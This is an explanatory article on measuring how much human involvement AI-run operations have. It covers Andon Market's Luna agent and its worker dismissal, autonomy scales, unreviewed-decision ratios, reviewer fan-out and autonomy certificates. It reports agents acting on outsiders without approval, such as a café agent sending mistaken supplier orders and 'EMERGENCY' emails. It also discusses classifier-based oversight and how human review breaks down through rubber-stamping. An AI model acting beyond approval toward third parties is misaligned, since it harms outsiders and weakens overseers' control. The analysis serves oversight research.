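# Measuring How Much Human Involvement an AI-Run Operation Has

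## What counts as human involvement in an AI-run operation

An AI-run operation is a business, public service or research project in which an artificial intelligence system makes many of the decisions that people would ordinarily make. Human involvement is whatever people still contribute, such as setting goals, doing part of the work, checking results or approving particular actions. The amount differs widely between operations described as AI-run, and outsiders usually have to rely on the operator's account of it. Anyone measuring it has to decide first which human acts to count.

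Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, shows why that is hard. Andon Labs, an AI research company, opened the shop in April 2026 and put a system called Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. The company told Luna to start a shop and run it profitably. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of them, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

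### Who fired the worker

Perrigo (2026) attributed the firing to the model in the headline *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs likewise called it the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human, but added that "we had to remind her to act".

The reminder was substantial. Luna had written a staff handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. The handbook then "disappeared" from the system's memory, as Andon Labs put it, and for weeks nothing happened. Eventually the company told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the rules and to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Luna first recommended only a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. An Andon Labs staff member told it that the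 worker had already had warnings, and after more prompting it recommended dismissal. People at the company reviewed that recommendation and carried it out, Stan reports. Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, Pirate Wires (2026) adds, which in practice meant a person had to do it.

The accounts do not quite agree about the earlier warnings. In Stan's version, Luna had been issuing them for months and had arranged extra training; in The Star's version, it routinely forgave the lateness. The difference matters because a staff member's remark about past warnings came between the milder recommendation and the harsher one. If Luna had issued the warnings, the staff member was reminding it of its own actions; otherwise, a person supplied an important part of the case for dismissal.

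However, the prompts alone did not determine the decision. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. If models respond differently to the same situation, the decision must depend partly on the model. The question "Who fired the worker?" therefore has no single answer, and it helps to break it into parts.

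### The agent and the people around it

Luna is an AI agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Others use the term more loosely. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition and noted that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools, but neither specifies how much of the work people do.

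People can take four roles around an agent: direction-setting, execution, review and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing goals and tasks. At Andon Market, the founders did this at the outset by telling Luna to run a shop at a profit, and Luna has since chosen goals and tasks within that instruction. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) likened Luna's position to a chief executive's, since it decides what to sell and at what price. The founders' instruction would take up only a line or two in a log, but every later choice depends on it.

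Execution means carrying out the task. Luna sends the emails and places the orders. People stock the shelves, serve the customers and, in this instance, broke the bad news. A shop run by a language model will involve a lot of human execution because the model has no body, but "AI-run" is usually a claim about who makes the decisions, not who does the physical work. The two are easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) described the premise of an earlier Andon Labs project, a vending machine in Anthropic's office, as an agent running a business "with no human input", which could mean that people made no decisions or that they did none of the work.

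Review means checking an action or output, before or after it takes effect. Authorization means giving the approval that a consequential action needs to go ahead. Each can occur without the other, although people often describe both as a human "signing off". A manager might read every order the following morning but have no power to stop any of them, or might hold a veto but approve every order unread. The second case is rubber-stamping, which means approving AI proposals without forming an independent judgment of them.

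Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice about two weeks after the shop opened, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules, and states that no human approved them first. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders said they were "monitoring every interaction". Both statements can be true if people review all of the routine purchases but authorize none of them. The dismissal was different. Luna could recommend it, but Andon Labs had to end the employment because it is the legal employer of everyone who works there.

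### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A common shorthand places the person relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting, but a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale of autonomy on the roles a user can play, and its "approver" and "observer" roles are near equivalents of the first two positions.

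These labels fit types of action better than whole operations. Andon Market had a human in the loop for the dismissal and, according to the founders, a human on the loop for the greeting cards. A company that advertises "a human in the loop" tells its customers very little unless it names the actions that require human approval.

Being on the loop also depends on time. Someone who reads an agent's messages an hour after they go out is reviewing them, and can perhaps limit the damage but not prevent it. Willison (2026), a software developer, objected on these grounds to an AI-run café whose agent sent mistaken orders to suppliers, then repeatedly wrote to the suppliers under the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the orders. The agent also sent the police an application that they returned for revision. Willison argues that people should stay in the loop for any outbound action that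 affects outsiders, because the supplier or the police officer never agreed to take part in the experiment. Requiring approval slows the operation, and it defeats some of the purpose for a research company, which learns less about how the agent behaves alone.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether anyone is really on the loop. The worker at Andon Market was late repeatedly before the company stepped in. Someone in the shop could not have told whether the company's staff had noticed early and held back to see what Luna would do, or had not been looking.

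### Four readings of autonomy

Autonomy here means independence from people. The same system can have four different amounts of it, depending on where one looks.

Declared autonomy is the degree of independence that an operator claims for its system. Andon Market's home page called the shop the city's "first AI-owned boutique", and the press tends to repeat such claims, as Leib (2026) did for ABC News in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The post in Luna's voice is also a declaration, because it is an agent's description of its own independence published on its operator's website. It replied to someone who had asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones. The post said that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day and "Most happen without human input", and it gave a few examples but no logs.

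Configured autonomy is how much independence the system's code and permission settings allow. Claudius, the agent that ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for Anthropic and Andon Labs, could place individual orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. That limit is part of Claudius's configured autonomy regardless of how much it actually spent per order.

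Observed autonomy is how independently an AI acts, as shown by records of its actual operation. In its post, Luna had answered "technically yes" to the question of whether it could fire people. When the occasion came, the reported logs showed that staff prompted Luna, it made a recommendation, and after more prompting it made a second one.

Effective autonomy is how independently the AI runs the operation, not counting human steps that change nothing. It is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the person.

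The four figures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a retailer announces that an AI agent handles all its refunds without human involvement, and 1,000 refunds go through in a month. The declared figure is 1,000 refunds with no person involved. However, the system is set to hold any refund above $100 until a clerk approves it, and 200 of the month's refunds are that large, so the configured figure is 800. According to the logs, clerks also stepped into 100 smaller cases after customers complained, and changed the outcome in each, so the observed figure is 700. In 190 of the 200 compulsory approvals, the clerk clicked "approve" within seconds without opening the file, and would have done so whatever the agent proposed. In the other ten, the clerk read the file and corrected the amount. People therefore made a difference in 110 cases, so the effective figure is 890.

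So the retailer overstated its agent's independence, and a careful auditor who checked only the logs would have understated it. The last step is weak because it assumes that the clerk would have approved whatever the agent proposed. A quick click is only weak evidence of that, since an experienced clerk may need just a few seconds to see that a refund is fine and would have caught one that was not.

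### Autonomy and capability

An AI system's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a much weaker one can run unattended if its task is simple enough. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. Similarly, raising Claudius's limit from $80 to $800 would have made it more autonomous without making it better at choosing stock.

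Luna had wide freedom to run a shop but could not retain its own handbook. The freedom an operator gives an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is capable enough to warrant it. A high score on an ability test, in turn, does not indicate how many people work behind the product.

In Feng and colleagues' definition, the "user" can be another AI agent. An agent that seeks approval from a second agent at every step would therefore count as having low autonomy on their scale, even if no human is involved. A measure of human involvement should count only the humans.

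### Workers who run the service and workers who trained the model

Modern AI systems also depend on a great deal of training labour, which people do before the system is switched on. They label images, write sample answers and rate the model's attempts. Every system built this way involves training labour, including one that then runs for a year untouched. Operating labour is the work people do while the service is running, such as answering queries the software cannot handle or correcting its output before a customer sees it.

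A rough way to tell labellers from operating staff is to consider what would happen if they stopped work today. The existing model would go on working as before without the labellers, but without the operating staff, orders would pile up or errors would reach customers. Some jobs do both, as when a worker corrects a live answer and the company later trains the next model on the correction. That work belongs in the operating count because the correction changed what the customer received. An operator that calls such staff "trainers" or "annotators" can make a heavily staffed service look automatic, while counting everyone who ever labelled an image would make every AI system look manual.

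### Who relies on the figure

Customers need to know whether a person may read what they type and whether anyone will catch a mistake. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users of agents misunderstood when they had to take over. A user who wrongly believes someone else is monitoring the agent can leave it unmonitored. Investors want to know whether costs will grow with sales. If hidden staff handle a third of the orders, doubling the orders probably means hiring, and a valuation based on software margins will be too high.

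A wrong figure for human involvement leads regulators to apply the wrong rules to an operation. This risk grows as governments consider making automation a legal category, as Argentina's has with a bill for "Automated Companies". Courts have to find someone to hold responsible. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law needs to identify which agent caused a harm before it can decide who pays, and needs a way to connect an agent's acts to the humans behind it. *From Hire to Fire*, an article on AI and workplace liability, treats human involvement as a central issue when a worker claims wrongful termination by a machine. In a case like Andon Market's, a court that accepted the headline would overlook the staff member whose prompting came before the recommendation to dismiss.

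Safety researchers use such episodes to judge what AI systems already do without people. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, records that the AI fired the worker for repeated lateness. A count of autonomous dismissals based on such entries would include this one, even though Luna had not dealt with the lateness until people raised it. It would be just as wrong to conclude from one intervention that staff were really running the whole shop. By its own account, Luna had been placing orders and changing work schedules without prior approval since the first weeks.

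## Counting the share of decisions made without human review

The most direct measure of human involvement is the unreviewed share, which is the number of decisions no person reviewed in a given period divided by the total number the operation made in that period. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing what to count, and two honest analysts who choose differently can get very different figures for the same operation.

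### Boundary, decision and review

An analyst first has to decide which activities, people and weeks count as part of the operation. Suppose a shop's AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, nobody reviews 9,760 of them, and the staff at the till make another 2,000 decisions themselves. The unreviewed share is 97.6% of the agent's decisions but 81.3% of the whole shop's, because the staff's decisions add to the total without adding to the unreviewed ones. If a support firm's employees check the agent's replies, an analyst who counts only people on the shop's payroll will miss those reviews.

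A decision should be defined clearly enough that someone else going through the same logs would reach the same count. One workable definition is a choice that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message, moving money or altering a price. This excludes intermediate steps like looking up a stock level, but it also excludes choices not to act, which usually leave no log entry. For example, Luna did nothing about an employee's lateness for weeks. That mattered more than most of the orders Luna placed, but a count of logged actions would miss it.

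To count reviews made before or after an action, an analyst needs a record of who opened each item, when they opened it, and whether they could still change or reverse it. This record cannot show whether the reviewer thought about the item, so that requires a separate test.

### One week in an invented shop

The shop makes 10,000 decisions a week: 9,000 customer replies with no money at stake, 950 refunds and price changes worth $20,000, and 50 supplier orders worth $80,000. A person approves each order before it is placed. Someone checks a fifth of the refunds and price changes, by both number and value, the morning after they are made, and nobody reads the replies.

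| Kind of decision | Number | Value | Reviewed by a person | Unreviewed, by number | Unreviewed, by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer replies | 9,000 | $0 | 0 | 9,000 | $0 |
| Refunds and price changes | 950 | $20,000 | 190 ($4,000) | 760 | $16,000 |
| Supplier orders | 50 | $80,000 | 50 ($80,000) | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 10,000 | $100,000 | 240 ($84,000) | 9,760 | $16,000 |

The unreviewed share is 97.6% by count and 16% by value. Both figures are the total weight of the unreviewed decisions divided by the total weight of all decisions. Each decision has a weight of 1 in the share by count and a weight equal to its dollar value in the share by value. An operator would probably quote the first figure to attract investors and the second to reassure its bank.

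Weighting by money gets closer to what people care about, but it gives all 9,000 replies a weight of zero. The agent could wrongly tell every customer that a snack contains no nuts, and the share by value would still be 16%. An analyst could assign each reply a dollar value to cover the harm a bad one might do. At $1 a reply the share rises to 22.9%, and at $10 it rises to 55.8%, but an analyst can't determine the right value from the shop's records. Dollar value can also exaggerate the stakes, since the shop may be able to return a mistaken $1,600 order for little more than the cost of postage. A breakdown by type of decision, like the table above, is therefore more useful than any single weighted figure.

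### Splitting and bundling

The share by count also changes when the same work is recorded differently. Suppose the analyst counts tool calls, which are the individual operations that an agent's software performs. If a reply takes three calls, a refund or price change takes four, and a supplier order takes 20, the week now contains 31,800 "decisions". The unreviewed share is 99.2% if only the final call in each reviewed action counts as reviewed, and 94.5% if the calls leading up to it count too.

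Splitting only the reviewed work lowers the unreviewed share. If each supplier order covers 20 products and the system asks for approval product by product, the 50 orders become 1,000 reviewed decisions and the share falls to 89.1%. Bundling the orders raises it again, to 98.1% if the owner approves all 50 as one weekly purchasing plan. The share by value stays at 16% in all of these cases if the analyst divides each action's value among its parts and counts the parts as reviewed whenever a person reviewed the whole. Despite its other faults, the share by value is worth reporting alongside the count for this reason.

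Per-step figures have the same weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. A step might be one tool call in one system and a whole subtask in another, so two systems that stop after ten steps could have done very different amounts of work.

### Published ratios

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of AI agents that design and test molecules, propose a mandatory human-intervention rate:

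R_H = N_gate / N_decision

N_gate is the number of mandatory human gates, and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A gate is "an intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue". Monitoring, inspection after the fact, emergency stops and constraints that people set at the start do not count as gates when the agent can otherwise proceed.

This makes the numerator fairly strict. In the invented shop, only the 50 order approvals are gates, because refunds and price changes go through whether or not anyone checks them the next morning. The denominator is much looser, because the analyst has to decide which decisions are consequential. Counting all 10,000 gives an R_H of 0.5%, counting only those involving money gives 5%, and counting only the supplier orders gives 100%.

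R_H also doesn't reflect where a gate sits. Li and colleagues mention AutoLabs, a system that writes laboratory procedures which a person must verify before the instruments run. If a system like that made 100 consequential decisions on the way to a procedure and had one gate at the end, R_H would be 1%, yet no experiment could run without the person. Subtracting R_H from one doesn't give the unreviewed share, because R_H leaves out every optional or later review and one gate can cover many decisions.

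Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, use the task as their unit and score supply-chain agents on two ratios. The Initiative Rate is IR = N_I / N, where N is the number of executable tasks and N_I is the number that the agent generated itself. The Consultation Rate is CR = N_C / N, where N_C is the number of tasks that required outside information or approval. The composite Autonomy Score is:

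AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

The analyst can choose any non-negative weights that add up to 1. Suppose an agent had 100 tasks, generated 60 of them itself, and consulted someone on 10. With equal weights it scores 0.75, and other weights can produce anything from 0.60 to 0.90. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one task. If the agent splits each of its own 60 tasks into three and still consults someone on only 10, its equal-weight score rises to 0.89.

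The score has the same problem as Feng and colleagues' scale as a measure of human involvement, because the agent can consult another agent or software instead of a person. Trumpler and colleagues tested the score on a simulated beer supply chain in which the "user" was a function that approved every request. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, although no human took part in the decisions. The score also omits tasks that a person and an agent plan or carry out together, which may involve more human work than an approval does.

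Similar names can also cause confusion. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for mixed teams of people and agents, uses a Human Intervention Rate, the share of all participants' steps that humans take. A customer who tells a booking agent which cabin she wants raises that rate, but doesn't change R_H if the agent could have gone ahead without asking. A rate of 10% on one measure therefore doesn't correspond to any particular rate on the other.

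### Sampling, late checks, standing rules and AI reviewers

Many operations have arrangements that fall somewhere between a person approving each action and nobody looking at all.

Sampled review is the simplest to handle. If the shop picks its 190 refunds and price changes at random and finds four errors, the best estimate is that the other 760 contain about 16 more. Those 760 still count as unreviewed, because nobody checked them. The shop could instead check the 190 largest. If those accounted for 60% of the money, the shop's unreviewed share by value would drop from 16% to 8%, but the reviewers would learn little about the error rate among the smaller ones. A report should therefore give the selection method as well as the sampling rate.

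Review after the fact is more useful when the action can still be reversed. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats a referral to a person as too slow if the expected wait is longer than the period in which the action can be undone without compounding cost. The same test works for later checks. An analyst should count later checks as reviews, but list them in a separate column from approvals and record the typical delay.

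Decisions made under standing rules are harder to classify. The shop's owner might tell the agent that refunds under $30 need no approval, a single human decision that would then govern hundreds of refunds. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user sets which folders and network servers the agent can reach, and within those limits the agent can run commands with fewer requests for permission. It is better to count actions taken under such rules as unreviewed. Otherwise almost any software would look fully supervised, since people choose its settings. Stating separately what the rules are, how many decisions they cover and when a person last revised them keeps a tightly restricted agent from looking the same as an unrestricted one.

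A decision reviewed only by another AI counts as made without human review, however good the AI's review is. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans. In this mode, a classifier that sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe does most of the checking that users used to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that a person receives a request if the agent persists with actions that the classifier keeps blocking. Anthropic argued for the change partly on the grounds that users had been approving 97% of requests, which suggested habit, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The new arrangement may well be safer than the old one even though it sharply raises the share of decisions made without human review, so it would be a mistake to treat that share as a measure of danger. AI checks should also have their own column.

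More human reviews do not necessarily mean better oversight either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. It argues that the second can have the worse outcome because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. This result comes from a model of how reviewers tire, not from a study of people, but it points to the reviewer's time, which counts of decisions leave out.

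### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time: how long a person can ignore it before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long the person then needs to get it going again. They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work happens in the operator's head and is hard to time. From these two quantities they derive the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and the fan-out, an estimate of how many robots that person can run at once:

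Attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Suppose an AI agent can work unattended for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of a supervisor's time. It takes up three of every 30 minutes, or 10% of the supervisor's attention, so the fan-out, the number of such agents one supervisor can handle, is ten.

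Ten is almost certainly too many. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long operators left them alone in practice. Operators stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals when they did not trust it. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time to get the fan-out. The distinction matters because a machine can be active while it has its operator's full attention. For example, a car is moving almost all the time that its driver is steering it, but the driver cannot drive a second car at the same time.

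Interaction time also grows with the number of machines, because the supervisor must first work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing. If the supervisor in the example looks in after 12 minutes instead of 27, and switching between agents adds two minutes to each visit, the fan-out is 17/5, or 3.4. That is close to what some programmers do. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, and eight said they usually run three. One described handing out small, isolated jobs across 20 sessions, which is what the formula would predict for work that needs little attention.

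These averages take no account of queues. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that a robot learning to handle test tubes needed 42 seconds of human help in 1,365 seconds of operation. Ten such robots would occupy 30.8% of one operator's time on average, but the paper cautions that this puts no limit on how many could call for help at once. *SARC* addresses the waiting with a standard queueing model. For a single reviewer, the average wait in that model is:

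Average wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

Load is the fraction of the reviewer's time spent on requests. Five agents that each need three minutes of attention every half hour put the load at 50%, and the average wait is three minutes. With nine agents, the load is 90% and the average wait is 27 minutes, which equals the time each agent runs unattended. The model assumes that requests keep arriving at the same average rate, so it overstates the delay for agents that stop work while they wait. Even so, the steep rise in waiting time near full load is a good reason to plan for far fewer agents than the theoretical fan-out.

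Time-based measures can be misleading too. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by making it drive more slowly, and slowness would inflate an AI agent's time in the same way. The measured time can also increase because the reviewer changed, without any change in the agent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That gain reflects the classifier taking over approvals and does not show that the agent needs less checking.

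Outsiders can use the same arithmetic to quickly test an operator's claims. A full-time reviewer has 2,400 minutes in a 40-hour week. If the invented shop employed one reviewer and claimed that a person checked all 10,000 decisions, the reviewer would have had about 14 seconds for each, working without a break. The 240 reviews it actually reports would allow ten minutes each, which is plausible.

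### What a reported share has to state

Readers can interpret a percentage only if they know how the operator produced it. The invented shop could explain this in less than a page.

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary and period | The agent's decisions in one ordinary week; excludes 2,000 decisions by till staff |
| Unit | A reply sent, a refund or price change made, or a supplier order placed; tool calls not counted separately |
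| Definition of review | A named person opened the item and had the power to change or reverse it |
| Selection | Every order, a random fifth of refunds and price changes, no replies |
| Timing | Orders before they go out; refunds and price changes the next morning |
| Result by count | 9,760 of 10,000 unreviewed (97.6%) |
| Result by value | $16,000 of $100,000 unreviewed (16%), with replies valued at zero |
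| Standing rules | The text of each rule, the number of decisions it covered and the date a person last revised it |
| AI checks | The number of decisions that another AI checked, listed apart from human reviews |
| Reviewer time | Hours that people spent on the 240 reviews |
| Evidence | Which logs the count came from, who did the counting and whether outsiders can repeat it |

Comparing two operations also requires knowing the standard of reliability each was trying to meet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An operator with a high unreviewed share may have a better agent or may accept more mistakes.

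## Autonomy levels and how a system is assigned one

An autonomy level is a single number, on a short scale, for how independently of people a system works. It looks like an easier substitute for an unreviewed share, which takes a lot of labour and access to an operation's records to work out. Engineers have used such scales for nearly fifty years, and AI agents now have several of their own. The evidence behind a level varies, so two products labelled "level 4" may have little in common. Sometimes the maker just states what it designed the system to do. In other schemes, somebody reads the system's code, tests how much help it needs, or asks the people who work with it for their opinion.

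### Ten levels, then separate functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, researchers at MIT, drew up the best-known early scale in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

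The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for measuring human involvement. If the manager is away for the day, no actions go through at level 5, but all of them do at level 6. Both arrangements might appear in a log as "subject to human approval".

The ten levels suit a system that performs one kind of function. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When the invented retailer's agent handles a refund above $100, it collects the order history and works out what the customer is owed, a clerk approves the amount, and the agent pays it. Three of the functions are almost fully automatic, but the choice of action needs a person. Averaging the four ratings would make the system look mostly automatic and hide the clerk's power to stop any of these payments.

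### Vehicle levels record what the maker intended

The most familiar levels are those for cars, defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. At level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency interventions from the car. A level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 feature controls both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 the system also handles its own failures under those conditions, such as by stopping somewhere safe. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, reduce the distinctions to how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving, and who provides the fallback.

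Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a level according to its design intent, not measurements taken on the road. A prototype intended for level 4 is level 4 even if a test driver takes the wheel every few miles. A level 2 car that travels 100 miles without a correction from its driver remains level 2, because the driver was supposed to supervise throughout.

That makes sense for a standard meant to settle who is responsible for what, but it means a J3016 level doesn't show how often people stepped in. The level is a form of declared autonomy, though the standard at least defines what the declaration means.

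### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate the five user roles on their scale by describing one agent at every level. The model, tools, computer and user's request stay the same, and only the design of the interaction changes. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do | Examples as of June 2025 |
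|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Leaves the planning to the user; suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | Direct the whole job; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share of the tasks while the user does the rest | Edit the agent's work and take over any part at any time | OpenAI Operator |
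| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking the user for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the work and request changes, but not necessarily take control | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Approve, reject or supply what is missing; set conditions for approval in advance | Devin, SWE-agent |
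| 5 | Observer | Produces the entire report and finds its own way around obstacles | Read the activity logs or shut the agent down | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 can depend on how an agent words a question. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it. If the user says no, the level 4 agent offers other formats to choose from. In a log, either exchange might appear as one question and one answer.

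Counting messages would not reveal a system's level, because contact between user and agent peaks at level 2. A level 1 assistant that its user rarely calls on and a level 5 agent that nobody can talk to would both produce few messages, even though the level 1 user does nearly all the work and the level 5 user does none.

At Level 5, the observer can end the whole run but can't correct individual steps, which is less control than the phrase "human oversight" usually suggests. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound when nobody can correct them. They make exceptions for sealed-off environments and for material so complex that a user's contributions would make the result worse.

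### Assisted evaluation

A developer can choose a level, but someone else may want to check it. Feng and colleagues propose a test for this, which they call an assisted evaluation. The agent works through a set of benchmark tasks with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI. The tester first sets a threshold T, such as a minimum accuracy, and then proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is a level 5 agent.
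2. If it falls short, the next round adds the kind of involvement typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections. Further rounds add consultation, then collaboration, and so on until the agent reaches T.
3. The user keeps a log or diary of what they did. The tester compares the record from the successful round with the descriptions of the five levels and assigns the closest one.

Placing an agent at level 1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, the tester can start at the level they expect, then reduce the help if the agent succeeds or increase it if the agent fails.

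Suppose a tester sets the threshold T at 90% for an agent that settles refund disputes. The agent gets 72% right alone, 84% with approvals and rejections, and 93% when it can also ask for advice, so it is a level 3 agent. It would be at level 4 with T at 80%, and at level 5 with T at 70%. The level therefore means little unless the tester publishes T with it.

The standby user's knowledge also affects the result, because even a bare rejection gives the agent information. If each dispute has three possible outcomes and the user knows the right one, the agent can propose them in turn until the user accepts. It would then score 100% with only approvals and rejections, and the tester would place it at level 4 even though the user had supplied the answers. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this problem. More help may also fail to raise the score, because Feng and colleagues expect users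 to make some kinds of work worse.

The biggest limitation is that the test finds the least help an agent needs to meet a standard, while operators may provide more or less. The retailer could run its level 3 agent with nobody on duty and accept wrong outcomes in 28% of disputes. A cautious bank could approve every step of an agent that had passed at level 5. The result helps operators decide how much human support an agent should have, but it doesn't show how much the agent gets. The test also fits awkwardly with the view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, since a better model could raise the tested level without any change to the user's controls.

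### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using such tests to support autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue it, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation organisation METR, or a company.

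The developer would submit a working copy of the agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are similar arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run its own private evaluations. If the results matched the case, it would issue the certificate, which would accompany the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents could read it. If not, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case.

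A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, since either can change when an agent turns to its user. Letting an agent alter a database, for example, gives the user new actions to approve. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but developers who change models and prompts every few weeks would still be renewing the certificate constantly.

One use would be to direct safety testing. Examiners could concentrate on long-term planning in level 4 and 5 agents, and on how level 2 and 3 agents decide when to ask for feedback. Another would be to help engineers combine agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit it.

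However, the certificate gives only an agent's maximum autonomy level. It wouldn't record how often a level 4 agent asked its user for approval, or whether that user was a person. Feng and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the level when judging danger. They consider the risks similar for a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval.

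### A scale for general AI and a scale for AI research

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already included a scale of autonomy in *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper on how to track progress towards AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Its levels run from no AI at level 0, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent at level 5. These roles belong to the AI, whereas those on Feng and colleagues' later scale belong to the user, which can cause confusion. The "consultant" at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale is an AI that does substantial work when a person calls on it, while the "consultant" at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale is the person the agent consults.

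Morris and colleagues also link each step to the capabilities that "unlock" it. Feng and colleagues object that powerful models make agents more effective at every level, not just the higher ones. Morris and colleagues do accept that a lower level may suit a particular task even when a higher one is possible, which narrows the disagreement.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, rates the automation of AI research in finer detail. Following the example of O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations, it divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls these levels AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level". Epoch AI defines them as follows.

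| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
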